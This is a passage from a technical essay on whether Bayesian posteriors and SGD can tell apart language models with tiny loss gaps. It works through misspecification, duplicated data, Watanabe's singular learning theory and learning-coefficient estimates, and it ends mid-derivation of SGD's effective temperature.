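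A single exponent may also be too crude. *Robust Model Selection for Discovery of Latent Mechanistic Processes* (2026) fits bell-shaped clusters to data from two skewed ones. The coarsened posterior does well when the two clusters are equally skewed, but when they aren't, it overfits the more skewed one. Text would probably cause the same problem, since a network models some kinds of writing much better than others.

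Huggins and Miller instead draw many new datasets from the original one, compute the posterior for each, and average the results. If two models are equally good, the averaged probability of each tends to one half, provided the resampled datasets are sufficiently small relative to the original. They find that about 100 resampled datasets are usually enough, which is practical for a regression but not for pretraining a language model.

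### Dependent and duplicated text

The σ√n formula assumed that loss differences on different tokens are independent, but they generally are not. If A is better at legal prose and B at recipes, most tokens in a contract favour A and most tokens in a recipe favour B, so the dataset contains far fewer independent pieces of evidence than tokens. The likelihood is still exact, and the bound for a true hypothesis still holds.

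If documents are m tokens long and the loss differences on any two tokens in a document have correlation ρ, the variance of the total grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With documents of 1,000 tokens, a correlation of 0.01 multiplies the variance by 11. In the example with σ = 0.01, after ten trillion tokens the worse model would be ahead about 46% of the time rather than 38%, and the better model would need 4.4 × 10¹⁵ tokens for a lead of two standard deviations.

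Dependence slows the averaging but does not necessarily prevent it. In *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, Shalizi (2009) studies data with complicated dependencies and hypotheses that are all wrong. He mainly assumes that each hypothesis's average log-likelihood per observation, relative to the true source, converges to a fixed value. With further conditions on the prior, he proves that the posterior density of a hypothesis shrinks exponentially, at a rate equal to the gap between its long-run loss and the best available. The odds formula therefore has the right form in the limit, but we cannot conclude from the theorem whether ten trillion tokens are enough for a particular pair of models.

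Duplicated text is an extreme form of dependence. When a hundred websites copy the same article, the training likelihood includes a hundred factors for it, as though a hundred people had written the same words independently. A model that accounted for copying would give the later copies high probability after the first, so they would add very little evidence about how people write. If every document in the dataset appears four times, the expected lead over ten trillion tokens is still 10,000 nats in our example, but the standard deviation doubles to about 63,000, because there are a quarter as many independent documents and each one's chance fluctuation counts four times. The odds become more extreme, and the chance that they favour the worse model rises to 44%.

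Yang and Zhu considered whether a similar effect could explain the spurious certainty about evolutionary trees, since neighbouring positions in a gene do not evolve independently. They doubted it was the main cause, because dependence should be weaker outside genes, yet those regions tend to produce more extreme probabilities. Misspecification can evidently cause overconfidence even when the observations are close to independent.

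Repeated passes over the same data are simpler than copies on the web, because the source of the repetition is known. Once a learner has observed a token, every hypothesis gives probability 1 to finding the same token there on the next pass. The likelihood ratio for the second pass is therefore 1, and the odds don't change. Multiplying in the likelihood again on each of k passes would give a cold posterior with β = kn. With an even prior, four passes would turn odds of 100 to 1 into 100 million to 1 without any new evidence.

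## Singular learning theory and the price of complexity

The third premise is that the terms for the prior and for complexity grow more slowly than n. This is trivial for two fully specified hypotheses but less obvious for two regions of parameter space. Each region contains some settings that fit the data well and others that fit badly, and the part that fits well keeps shrinking as n grows, which counts against the region. Singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of Bayesian inference that Sumio Watanabe has developed for over two decades, gives the rate of this shrinkage.

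### Why regions need an integral

Suppose that A is now the hypothesis that a coin lands heads with some unknown probability p, where every value between 0 and 1 is equally plausible in advance, while B is still the fair coin. After 60 heads in 100 tosses, p = 0.6 fits best, and it beats the fair coin by 2.01 nats. A does not deserve full credit for this, because the value 0.6 came from the data. The probability of the data under A is an average over all values of p:

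P(D | A) = ∫ p⁶⁰ (1 − p)⁴⁰ dp, with p running from 0 to 1

Most values of p fit much worse than 0.6 and pull the average down. The negative logarithm of the integral is 69.41 nats, against 69.31 for the fair coin, so with equal prior odds the posterior odds are 1.1 to 1 in favour of the fair coin. With 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, the values are 676.3 for A and 693.1 for the fair coin, and the odds are about 22 million to 1 in favour of A.

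The figures for A are free energies, with the whole interval as the region U. The free energy exceeds the total loss of the best setting by 2.1 nats after 100 tosses and by 3.2 nats after 1,000. This excess is the penalty for the adjustable parameter, and it grows far more slowly than the evidence for p = 0.6 against the fair coin, which rises from 2 nats to 20.

Cullen and colleagues split the free energy into two parts:

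F_n(U) = posterior average of nL_n(w) + KL divergence of the posterior from the prior

The second part measures how far the data have narrowed down the region. A wide basin needs less narrowing than a thin one, so it has lower free energy if their losses are equal.

The free energy F_n(U) is also the total loss of a Bayesian learner who predicts each token in turn and updates within the region after each one. This follows because, according to *DSLT 2. Why Neural Networks obey Occam’s Razor*, an online introduction to the theory, one more observation raises the free energy on average by the loss of the posterior's averaged prediction on new data. The learner's total loss exceeds that of the best setting because the learner did not know that setting from the start.

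### The ordinary case

Near its minimum ŵ, a smooth loss with one parameter usually looks like a parabola:

L_n(w) ≈ L_n(ŵ) + (h/2)(w − ŵ)²

where h is the curvature. Putting this into the integral for the free energy gives a bell curve of width 1/√(nh), whose area is known:

∫ exp(−nL_n(w)) φ(w) dw ≈ exp(−nL_n(ŵ)) × φ(ŵ) × √(2π/(nh))

With d parameters there is one square-root factor for each direction. Taking minus the logarithm gives

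F_n ≈ nL_n(ŵ) + (d/2) log n + constant

The constant combines the curvatures, the factors of 2π and the prior density at the minimum. *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (Watanabe, 2012) identifies the first two terms with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which Schwarz introduced in 1978. *Non-Equilibrium Model Selection via Finite-Time Thermodynamics* (2026) interprets the second term as an entropic penalty for a posterior volume that shrinks as n^(−k/2) for k parameters.

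The complexity penalty is half of log n per parameter because the data determine each parameter to within about 1/√n. If a parameter could initially lie anywhere in an interval of length 1, ten trillion tokens narrow it to about one three-millionth of that interval. Specifying which of the three million parts it lies in takes 21.6 bits, or 15 nats. At that rate, the penalty for the 229.9 billion parameters of MiniMax's M2 model would be 0.34 nats per token over ten trillion tokens, several times the loss gap of 0.05 between the runs of Fazla and colleagues.

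*DSLT 2* illustrates the trade-off between fit and complexity by fitting curves to points scattered around a quadratic. A straight line has a loss of 0.9668, a quadratic 0.9283 and a cubic 0.9280. Their BIC values are 63.09, 62.80 and 64.83. The quadratic has the lowest BIC because the penalty for the cubic's extra parameter outweighs its slightly lower loss.

The ordinary formula works for comparing a quadratic with a cubic because they have different numbers of parameters, d, but two solutions of the same network have the same d. If both minima were parabolic in every direction, their (d/2) log n terms would cancel, and the solutions would differ only in their loss and constant terms. Complexity can therefore matter more as the data grow only if the solutions differ in how many directions the data can constrain.

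### Minima with free directions

Watanabe calls a model regular if different parameters always give different distributions and its Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly small parameter changes affect the distribution, is positive definite. He calls all other models singular. Neural networks are singular, and other models with layers or hidden variables generally are too.

In *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Filan interviews Murfet, a mathematician who studies what this implies for deep learning. Murfet distinguishes two ways that parameters can vary without changing the network's output. In many networks, one can double the weights going into a unit and halve those coming out, but this is possible almost everywhere, so it does not distinguish one solution from another. The other kind of variation is possible only at particular solutions, as in the earlier example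 of a weight matrix with a zero column.

Murfet's simplest example has ten parameters. Near one minimum, the loss rises as a sum of ten squares, one for each parameter. Near another, it rises as a sum of only eight, so two directions don't affect the loss and the data constrain only the other eight. The complexity term is therefore (10/2) log n at the first minimum and (8/2) log n at the second. The coefficient of log n is the local learning coefficient, λ, which is 5 at the first minimum and 4 at the second.

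Counting squares is not enough when the loss has a more complicated shape. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, therefore define λ by volume. Take a local minimum w* and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby settings whose population loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε approaches zero,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

for some constant c, a positive rational number λ and a positive whole number m, the multiplicity. If m = 1, halving an already small tolerance leaves a fraction 2^(−λ) of the volume, so specifying the settings takes λ more bits. A smaller λ means that nearly optimal settings are more plentiful.

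Lau and colleagues prove that λ, unlike the density at a single setting, does not change under smooth, reversible changes of coordinates. λ does depend on the data, since a weight that matters only for French text can vary without changing the loss if the source contains no French.

### The volume of low-loss settings in two examples

Let a and b each lie between −1 and 1, and let K be the excess of the population loss over its minimum. Consider first the regular loss K = a² + b². The settings with K ≤ ε form a disc of radius √ε, so

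V(ε) = πε

The exponent is 1, which is half the number of parameters, and there is no logarithm. Therefore λ = 1 and m = 1.

For the singular loss K = a²b², which Levine uses as an example, the minimum is the whole cross formed by the two axes. The condition K ≤ ε now means |ab| ≤ √ε. Take the quarter of the square where a and b are both positive. If a is below √ε, every value of b qualifies, which contributes an area of √ε. If a is larger, b can be at most √ε/a, and the area under this curve is

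∫ (√ε/a) da = √ε × log(1/√ε) = ½ √ε log(1/ε), with a running from √ε to 1

Adding up all four quarters gives

V(ε) = 4√ε + 2√ε log(1/ε)

For small ε the second term dominates, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. The logarithm arises because the strip of good settings along each axis widens towards the point where the axes cross. Although both losses have two parameters, at ε = 10⁻⁶ the disc has an area of about 0.000003 and the cross has an area of about 0.032, ten thousand times as much.

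To get from volume to free energy, consider the integral of exp(−nK) over the prior. Settings with K well below 1/n count almost in full, and those with K well above 1/n count for almost nothing. The integral is therefore roughly proportional to V(1/n), and minus its logarithm is

λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + constant

With a uniform prior on the square and n = 10¹³, the integral gives 30.2 nats for the first loss and 12.3 for the second. The λ log n terms are 29.9 and 15.0. For the second loss, subtracting log log n (3.4) gives 11.6, and the constant accounts for most of the remaining 0.7. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026) describes the convergence of a toy model with m = 2 as logarithmically slow.

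For general losses, Watanabe uses Hironaka's theorem that suitable changes of variables turn any singularity of this kind into products of powers. If the loss in the new variables contains the factor u^(2k), and the change of variables multiplies volumes by u^h, then the variable u contributes the ratio (h + 1)/(2k). λ is the smallest ratio over all the variables, and m is the largest number of variables that share this ratio in one set of coordinates.

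In a²b², both variables have the ratio 1/2, so the multiplicity is 2. For a² + b², substituting a = u and b = uv turns the loss into u²(1 + v²) and multiplies areas by u, so the ratio is (1 + 1)/2 = 1, as before. Watanabe also finds λ = 3/4 for a three-parameter network with K = (ab + c)² + a²b⁴, which is half the 3/2 of a regular model with three parameters.

*A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026) equivalently defines λ as the smallest pole of a certain function and m as the order of that pole. For our singular loss, integrating K^(−s) over one quarter of the square gives 1/(1 − 2s)². This becomes infinite at s = 1/2, so λ = 1/2, and the exponent 2 is the multiplicity m.

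### Watanabe's formula and its conditions

The volume calculation used the population loss, but the posterior depends on the empirical loss, which fluctuates. Watanabe's theorem covers this case:

F_n = nL_n(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + R_n

Here w₀ is a setting with the lowest population loss, and R_n is a random remainder whose distribution converges as n grows. In a regular model, λ = d/2 and m = 1, which gives the ordinary formula. In a singular model, λ is at most d/2 and often smaller. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) describes the result as a far-reaching generalisation of the Laplace approximation, the bell-curve calculation above.

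The same expansion applies to a small neighbourhood of a local minimum, with that neighbourhood's own λ. If the neighbourhood contains several equally good minima, the smallest λ among them determines the leading complexity term. The prior's density affects only the constant, as *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) notes for a reinforcement learning version of the formula.

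The theorem assumes independent observations, a bounded parameter space and a well-behaved prior. It also requires the log-probabilities to be analytic functions of the parameters, meaning that a power series can represent them near each point. Networks built from rectified linear units can violate this condition because those units have a kink at zero, but Levine notes that modern transformers often use smooth variants.

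The remaining condition concerns noise. Let f be the difference in loss on one observation between a setting w and the best setting w₀, so that f has mean K(w). Near the optimum, for some positive constant c,

K(w) ≥ c × (average of f²)

The variance of the loss difference must therefore be at most proportional to the loss gap. This condition held for the two coins when one hypothesis was true and failed when both were wrong. When it is met, the volume argument holds despite the noise. For settings with K near 1/n, the expected total difference is about 1 nat, and the condition limits the noise to a few nats at most, so the data neither rule out these settings nor greatly favour them.

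Watanabe states that the condition holds if the model can represent the true source or is regular for it, but generally fails otherwise. Large language models are singular and almost certainly misspecified, so the theorem does not automatically cover them. Anyone applying the formula to them has to assume that the condition holds or that the result is robust to its failure.

Nobody could find λ for a large network by resolving its singularities, but Watanabe's work also suggests a way to measure it. At inverse temperature β, the volume law implies that the average excess loss is about λ/β. Watanabe sets β to n/log n in the convention used here, at which point the average total loss matches the free energy to leading order. Lau and colleagues turn this into an estimate for a particular solution w*:

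λ ≈ (n/log n) × [average of L_n over sampled settings near w* − L_n(w*)]

If small disturbances of the weights hardly raise the loss, the estimate is low.

### A simpler region against a more accurate one

Let A and B be two regions of the same network's parameter space. A has the lower loss and B has the lower learning coefficient. Write ΔL for the loss of B minus that of A, and Δλ for the λ of A minus that of B, so that both are positive. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues subtract one free energy from the other and assume that the lower-order terms cancel. In the notation used here,

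log posterior odds of B against A ≈ Δλ log n − n ΔL

The simpler region B is ahead as long as

n / log n < Δλ / ΔL

and A is ahead from then on. Since n/log n keeps growing, the lead changes hands only once. Bayesian learning therefore favours a simpler, less accurate solution at first and switches to the more complex one when there is enough data to pay for it. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite small transformers whose training moved between two solutions in this order.

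The posterior can switch several times if there are several candidates. Suppose that the minima in Murfet's illustration use ten, nine and eight squares and have losses 0, 0.01 and 0.05 above the best. Ignoring constants, the posterior favours the eight-square solution up to about 49 observations, the nine-square solution up to about 280, and the ten-square solution after that.

*DSLT 2* checks the effect without relying on the formula, using a one-parameter model whose integrals are easy to compute numerically. The model has two minima, one flatter than the other. When they have equal loss, the flatter one has more posterior probability at every n. When the flatter one has slightly higher loss, this holds only until n is large enough for the loss gap to outweigh its larger volume.

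In the earlier example, a gap of 10⁻⁹ nats per token over ten trillion tokens gave A a lead of 10,000 nats. If A's learning coefficient is higher than B's by 1,000, the complexity term is 1,000 × 29.9, or about 29,900 nats. B is then ahead by 19,900 nats, and the odds are more than 10⁸⁶⁰⁰ to 1 in its favor. A would catch up only at about 31 trillion tokens. One percent more data would then add roughly 300 nats to A's side, taking the odds from even to 10¹³⁰ to 1.

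### The threshold for a decisive gap

Solving for the gap instead of the number of tokens gives the smallest difference in loss that can overcome a given difference in complexity:

ΔL = Δλ × (log n) / n

Below this threshold, the simpler region has a higher posterior probability than the region with the lower loss. The table gives the threshold for various differences in complexity, Δλ. The second column converts Δλ into the equivalent number of ordinary parameters, each of which adds one half to λ.

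| Δλ | Equivalent in ordinary parameters | Threshold at 10¹² tokens (nats per token) | Threshold at 10¹³ tokens | Threshold at 10¹⁴ tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | 1 | 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.5 × 10⁻¹² | 1.6 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 10³ | 2,000 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 10⁶ | 2 million | 2.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 10⁹ | 2 billion | 0.028 | 0.003 | 0.0003 |

These differences in complexity are small relative to the networks. Two million parameters are about nine millionths of the 229.9 billion in MiniMax's model, yet with a Δλ of 10⁶, a gap of a millionth of a nat per token is too small to decide between the models at ten trillion tokens. Earlier, we needed a gap of about 6 × 10⁻⁹ to overcome sampling noise between two misspecified models with σ = 0.01. Once Δλ exceeds about 2,100, the difference in complexity requires a larger gap than the noise does.

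The threshold agrees with the earlier calculation, in which a gap of 10⁻⁹ could offset 1.8 kilobytes of extra description. At 21.6 bits per ordinary parameter, 1.8 kilobytes is enough for 668 parameters, or a Δλ of 334, and 334 × 29.9 is again about 10,000 nats. In singular learning theory, however, the relevant parameters are only those that the data must determine, which may be far fewer than the network contains.

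These thresholds leave out the constant terms, which do not grow with n but can still matter. In the ordinary case, the full penalty for a parameter is ½ log(nh/2π), where h is the average curvature and the prior density is 1. Suppose that repairing a flaw takes extra weights that affect only one token in a billion, and that the curvature on those tokens is about 1. Then h is 10⁻⁹, and the penalty for each weight is 3.7 nats instead of 15. The repair could use about 2,700 such weights, rather than 668, before the total penalty exceeded its gain of 10,000 nats.

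The choice of unit has a similar effect. If we count each 1,000-token document as one observation, log n falls from 29.9 to 23.0. The free energy does not change, because the constant term rises by 6.9λ nats to compensate. Murfet and Troiani (2026), in *Programs as Singularities*, warn that terms of order log n, log log n and 1 can all compete, and treat the learning coefficient as a starting point for the theory. The threshold is therefore best read as an order of magnitude, and it probably overstates the gap needed for skills that matter only on rare text.

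### Regions with equal loss

If ΔL = 0, the complexity term decides, and the posterior odds in favour of the simpler region grow as

n^Δλ

apart from logarithmic factors and a constant. Unlike the odds between two exact parameter settings, these odds change with n, because the data eliminate the neighbours of one minimum faster than those of the other.

Growth by a power of n is much slower than the exponential growth that a loss gap produces. If Δλ is ½, the odds after ten trillion tokens are about three million to 1, and doubling the data multiplies them by only 1.4. With a fixed loss gap and an even prior, doubling the data squares the odds. But the power can be large. If Δλ is 1,000, the odds after the same ten trillion tokens are 10¹³⁰⁰⁰ to 1, so the posterior odds can be very uneven even when the losses are tied.

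Murfet and Troiani study such ties between computer programs, using a Bayesian learner that infers a program from examples of its inputs and outputs. They make the space of programs continuous by letting the machine that runs a program misread each entry of its code with some small probability. Two programs that give the right answer on every input have equal losses on any dataset, but misread entries may disturb one program more than the other. As the dataset grows, the posterior increasingly favours the program with the lower λ.

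They also show that a program's built-in error correction leads to upper bounds on its λ. A simple solution in this sense tolerates changes to its parameters, but need not have the shortest description. *Patterning* (2026) likewise treats λ as determining which of several equally accurate algorithms the posterior favours.

In the earlier example, two models differ only after a phrase absent from the training data. Weights that matter only after that phrase are free directions, so they add nothing to λ. Complexity can favour one of the two models only if producing its behaviour after the phrase also constrains how the network handles ordinary text. Even then, as Levine points out, the theory doesn't guarantee that the solution with the smaller λ is the one the developers intended.

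### What happens as the data grow

For a fixed pair of regions with different losses, n/log n eventually exceeds Δλ/ΔL as n grows. Where Watanabe's conditions hold, this establishes the third premise in the limit of infinite data, because the region with the lower loss then dominates the posterior whatever the finite difference in complexity. Murfet and Troiani similarly argue that a simple but wrong program may dominate the posterior at small to moderate n, but not in the limit.

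At ten trillion tokens, the theory alone does not determine whether a given loss gap is decisive. Since λ lies between zero and d/2, the leading terms allow thresholds anywhere from zero to 0.34 nats per token for a network with 229.9 billion parameters. The upper end would require one solution to use every parameter fully and the other to use almost none, which is hardly realistic. But even a Δλ of a millionth of d/2, about 115,000, gives a threshold of 3.4 × 10⁻⁷ nats per token, several hundred times the gap in the original example. Showing that a particular tiny gap is decisive therefore requires an estimate of Δλ and a reason to think the asymptotic formula is accurate at that n.

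The limit also assumes a fixed network, but developers tend to enlarge their networks as they collect more data. If Δλ, the difference in λ between competing solutions, grew in proportion to the number of parameters, and the number of parameters grew in proportion to n, then Δλ/n would stay constant. The threshold would then rise slowly, in proportion to log n, and a larger dataset would not make smaller loss gaps decisive.

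## Whether the free-energy formula holds at real data and model sizes

Watanabe's formula describes a fixed network as n grows without bound, but in practice n may be only a modest multiple of the number of parameters. Kimi K2 has about 15 training tokens for each of its trillion parameters, and the MiniMax model described earlier has about 127. Fifteen tokens per parameter may not be a large enough sample for the formula to hold.

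### Parameters against tokens

Since λ is at most d/2, the complexity term per token is at most

(d/2) × (log n)/n = (log n) / (2 × tokens per parameter)

With a trillion parameters and ten trillion tokens, this comes to 1.5 nats per token. For comparison, the billion-parameter model of Fazla and colleagues had a total loss of 2.63. The bound therefore allows the posterior to put more probability on a simple model that predicts text far worse than the best one available. At 100 tokens per parameter the figure is 0.15, still larger than most loss differences developers care about.

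So the size of n proves nothing by itself. We also need to know how far λ lies below d/2.

### Where the exact value is known

When mathematicians can compute λ, it is often well below the bound. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) cites the value for a linear network that multiplies two k × k matrices and has to learn the zero function. The network has 2k² parameters, so the bound is k², but for even k, λ is 3k²/8.

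The difference can be much greater in nonlinear networks. *A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning in Wide Neural Networks* (Watanabe, 2026) analyzes a network with 100 inputs, 10,000 hidden units and 100 outputs, which also has to learn to output zero. It has two million weights, but λ is at most about 13,737, compared with a bound of one million. Freezing the first layer at random values and training only the other million weights gives a λ of 500,000. Training both layers therefore makes λ at least 36 times smaller, despite doubling the number of trained weights, because it creates many more ways for the output to be nearly zero.

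Zero is an unusually easy target, though, and leaves every hidden unit redundant. In Kurumadani's formula, each hidden unit that the target needs adds half the number of its weights to the upper bound, and only surplus units add less than that. If the target needed 5,000 of the 10,000 units in Watanabe's network, the upper bound would be above 500,000. A language model that uses most of its capacity could therefore be much closer to d/2 than these examples suggest.

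Few exact results exist beyond such cases. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm that computes λ for any polynomial with rational coefficients, but only in two variables.

### Estimates for language models

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) point out in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* that the true λ of large transformers is unknown, so researchers use the sampling estimate of Lau and colleagues. The usual sampler takes SGD-like steps but adds random noise to each one, so the weights keep moving around the solution instead of settling.

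In theory the estimate is precise. If the model can represent the true source, the estimate's variance is at most about λ/(2 log n), so with λ = 1,000 and ten trillion tokens the standard deviation would be about 4. In practice the sampler is the weak point. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) tested five samplers on deep linear networks with between about 100,000 and 100 million parameters. These networks multiply several matrices in a row, and there is an exact formula for their λ.

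Every sampler gave accurate estimates on average at some step size, but many runs of the plain sampler diverged at those step sizes. Samplers that rescale the step for each parameter worked over a wider range of step sizes. One of these failed abruptly when the step was too large, giving estimates orders of magnitude above d/2. Hitchcock and Hoogland consider this an advantage, since the failure is easy to notice even when the true value is unknown. Another rescaling sampler got worse gradually, with no obvious warning. Hitchcock and Hoogland also explain that existing convergence proofs assume a limit on how fast the gradient can grow, and that deep linear networks violate it. Nobody has a theoretical explanation for why the estimates are as accurate as they are.

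Urdshals and colleagues found an indirect check for language models. They compressed Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters until the loss had risen by a set amount. Models with a higher estimated λ tolerated less compression, and when the compression method was to store each weight with fewer bits, the relation was linear over much of training. This is good evidence that the estimates track complexity. But an estimator that was wrong by a constant factor would also produce a straight line, so the check doesn't establish the absolute scale of λ.

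The threshold for a decisive loss gap depends on the absolute difference in λ between two solutions, which is harder to measure than λ itself. If λ were a billion and each estimate were accurate to 1%, the error would be about ten million. At ten trillion tokens, an error of that size would shift the threshold by about 3 × 10⁻⁵ nats per token, which is 30,000 times the gap of 10⁻⁹ in the original example. We could use such estimates to rank models of very different complexity, but not to determine whether a tiny gap is decisive.

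### A network that learns zero

Even an exact λ may be the wrong number to use. Vaintrob (2026), in *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it*, argues that the limit can be irrelevant at any realistic n, and gives an example with only 256 parameters. The input x is a single number from a standard normal distribution, and the network outputs

f(x) = Σ aᵢ tanh(bᵢx), summed over 128 hidden units

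The correct output is always zero, and setting all 128 of the aᵢ to zero produces it whatever the bᵢ are. Each of these 128 conditions adds at most one half to λ, so λ is at most 64. Vaintrob took 64 to be the exact value.

He then considers which errors a finite dataset can detect. One can write f as a sum of Hermite polynomials, a standard family suited to normally distributed inputs. The average squared output, which determines the excess loss, is then the sum of the squared coefficients:

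average of f(x)² = c₁² + c₃² + c₅² + …

Only odd terms appear because tanh is an odd function. Each term is a "mode", and the higher modes are very small. When the bᵢ lie between −1 and 1, c_k² shrinks roughly as exp(−πk^½). The π arises because tanh becomes infinite at a point in the complex plane π/2 away from the real line.

Over n examples, mode k changes the total loss by about n × c_k². If this is far below 1, the data cannot constrain the mode, and it behaves like a free direction. Ignoring constants, and assuming that the aᵢ keep the overall output near 1 in size, the detectable modes are those with

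k < (log n / π)²

At n = 10¹³, the cutoff is about 91, which leaves some 45 odd modes. Each detectable mode adds at most one half to the effective learning coefficient at that n, which we can call λ(n), so

λ(n) ≤ (log n)² / (4π²)

or about 23 at ten trillion examples.

Vaintrob conjectures that λ(n) grows in proportion to (log n)², which is a stronger claim than an upper bound of that form. The complexity term in the free energy is the integral of λ(n) over log n, so it would grow as (log n)³, whereas in Watanabe's formula it grows in proportion to log n. The mode count limits this term to (log n)³/(12π²), or 226 nats at ten trillion examples, compared with 1,916 for 64 × log n. Vaintrob's sampling experiment agreed with the conjecture, but he cautions that such sampling is notoriously finicky and that his measurement could be flawed. He concluded that the limiting value of λ(n) would appear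 only with more data than the visible universe could hold.

### The correction and what survives it

The limiting value of 64 was wrong. Gerraty, a doctoral student in singular learning theory, pointed out in the comments that the true λ is far smaller, and Watanabe wrote to Vaintrob to say the same. Watanabe quotes an exact formula for this architecture with uniformly distributed inputs, which gives λ = 5.65.

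Kurumadani's rule gives this number. It starts with the number of input weights attached to surplus units, here 128, and subtracts the powers in the power series of tanh, smallest first. The series contains only odd powers, and the 11 powers from 1 to 21 add up to 121. The remaining 7 covers 7/23 of the next term, so the total is 11.3 terms, and λ is half of that. Higher powers use up more of the 128 because small input weights make those terms nearly vanish, so the data hardly constrain them.

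Vaintrob accepted the correction but replied that the main point stands, because a mode-counting bound on the free energy still holds until n is very large. That threshold depends on the network's width. For 128 hidden units, the bound above allows λ(n) to reach its limit of 5.65 at about three million examples, so the published example no longer shows that the limit is out of reach. But the limit grows roughly as half the square root of the width. It is 50 for 10,000 hidden units, and the bound keeps λ(n) below that until n is about 2 × 10¹⁹. At ten trillion examples, the bound keeps λ(n) below its limit for networks with more than about 2,000 hidden units.

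Gerraty was inclined to accept the reply but objected to extending its argument to other networks, because the argument only works if λ grows with width. In a sufficiently wide two-layer linear network, λ does not depend on width. The same is true with a softmax added (the function that turns a language model's outputs into probabilities), and for some networks with rectified linear units. The amount of data needed to reach the limit might then stay constant as the network widens. Vaintrob agreed that λ is much lower for linear networks. His mode count also depends on the smoothness of tanh and on having a single input, and he does not expect a transformer to have such a tidy spectrum.

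He makes a separate argument for more realistic networks in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, where he considers two matrices whose product must reproduce a third. Singular learning theory gives a lower λ if some of the target's singular values, which measure the strength of its independent components, are exactly zero. But the singular values of trained networks' weight matrices tend to fall off as a power law, with no gap between large and negligible ones. He finds that treating the small ones as zero gives the wrong free energy, and even the wrong rate of growth, whatever the cutoff. He concedes that needing exponentially many examples in the worst case does not show that typical cases need so many.

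The free energy is still the right quantity for comparing regions, because it determines their posterior odds. Vaintrob agrees that estimates of λ are meaningful at the n used to make them. But we can't infer the complexity penalty at finite n from the limiting value of λ.

That failure can strengthen the original argument about tiny loss gaps. For the network with 10,000 hidden units, the limiting λ implies a complexity penalty of about 1,500 nats at ten trillion examples, but the mode count allows at most 226. A loss advantage of 2.3 × 10⁻¹¹ nats per example would therefore offset the penalty, rather than the 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ implied by the limiting λ. Complexity that is not yet detectable in the data adds little to the penalty, so a simpler but less accurate rival benefits less than the limiting formula suggests. Estimates of the penalty can also be too low. λ(n) rises with n in this example,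 so an estimate from a small dataset would understate the complexity at a large one, and a very broad prior adds a constant penalty for every weight that the data constrain.

### Which refinements repay their cost

Vaintrob's modes also show why comparing two fixed hypotheses can be misleading. As n grows, the posterior incorporates one faint mode after another. Similarly, a language model that still improves with more data still has patterns to learn. Between a model B and a better model A there may be thousands of intermediate models, each slightly more accurate and slightly more complex than the last.

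Watanabe also points out that when a network learns its own hidden features, the posterior can jump from one singularity to another as the data increase. The jump changes the set of functions the network effectively uses. This does not happen if the first layer is frozen.

It is therefore more useful to ask which refinements pay for themselves at a given n. If a refinement lowers the loss by g nats per token and raises the complexity cost by C nats, the posterior favours including it when

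n × g > C

Suppose, for illustration, that the i-th most valuable refinement lowers the loss by 1/i² nats per token, so the first lowers it by 1 nat and the second by 1/4. Suppose also that each refinement needs 100 ordinary parameters, and each parameter adds 15 nats to the free energy, so that C is 1,500 nats. With ten trillion tokens, each of about the first 82,000 refinements reduces the total loss by more than C. The last of them lowers the loss by only 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ nats per token.

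The refinements that lower the loss too little to offset their added complexity would together have lowered it by about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, 80,000 times as much. The posterior can therefore concentrate on models whose loss is measurably above the best possible, and still almost certainly exclude a particular flaw that raises the loss by 10⁻⁹. The exponential odds act directly on the individual flaw, not on the total shortfall.

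In this illustration, the number of worthwhile refinements and the total complexity penalty both grow as the square root of n, which is much faster than log n but slower than n. Quadrupling the data would double the number of refinements and halve the remaining shortfall.

All of this assumes that the network has spare capacity. If it could hold only 10,000 of these refinements, the best one left out would lower the loss by 10⁻⁸ nats per token, and no amount of data would make the network learn it unless it replaced something less valuable. A flaw that raises the loss by 10⁻⁹ nats per token would then remain in the posterior, even though repairing it would save 10,000 nats in total and add far less than that to the complexity term.

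We don't know how large a complexity penalty a typical repair carries, but some evidence suggests that useful changes can be small. Urdshals and colleagues cite an experiment on RoBERTa, a language model with 335 million parameters, in which adjusting only 200 parameters reached 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning on a new task. At 15 nats per parameter, the penalty for such a change would be 3,000 nats, which a gain of 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ nats per token would offset over ten trillion tokens. They caution that it is unclear how the number of adjusted parameters relates to the effective dimension of the whole pretrained model. The change also built on what the model had already learned, so a repair that needs a new ability could carry a far larger penalty.

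## What stochastic gradient descent samples from, and what it can reach

The fourth premise is that SGD selects between hypotheses as the posterior does. In the posterior, the dataset size n multiplies the loss. Under simplifying assumptions, SGD also settles into a distribution proportional to exp(−βL), but its β depends on the batch size and the learning rate, not on n.

### The inverse temperature of SGD

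Consider one weight w near a minimum at w = 0, where the loss has curvature h and the gradient is hw. If the gradient varies between examples with variance σ², the estimate from a batch of B examples has an error e with variance σ²/B, and each step gives

w_{t+1} = (1 − ηh) w_t − ηe

The first term pulls the weight towards the minimum and the second scatters it. If v is the long-run variance of w, the two effects balance when

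v = (1 − ηh)² v + η²σ²/B

For small ηh, the solution is v = ησ²/(2Bh). A distribution proportional to exp(−βL) has variance 1/(βh), so the two match if

β = 2B/(ησ²)

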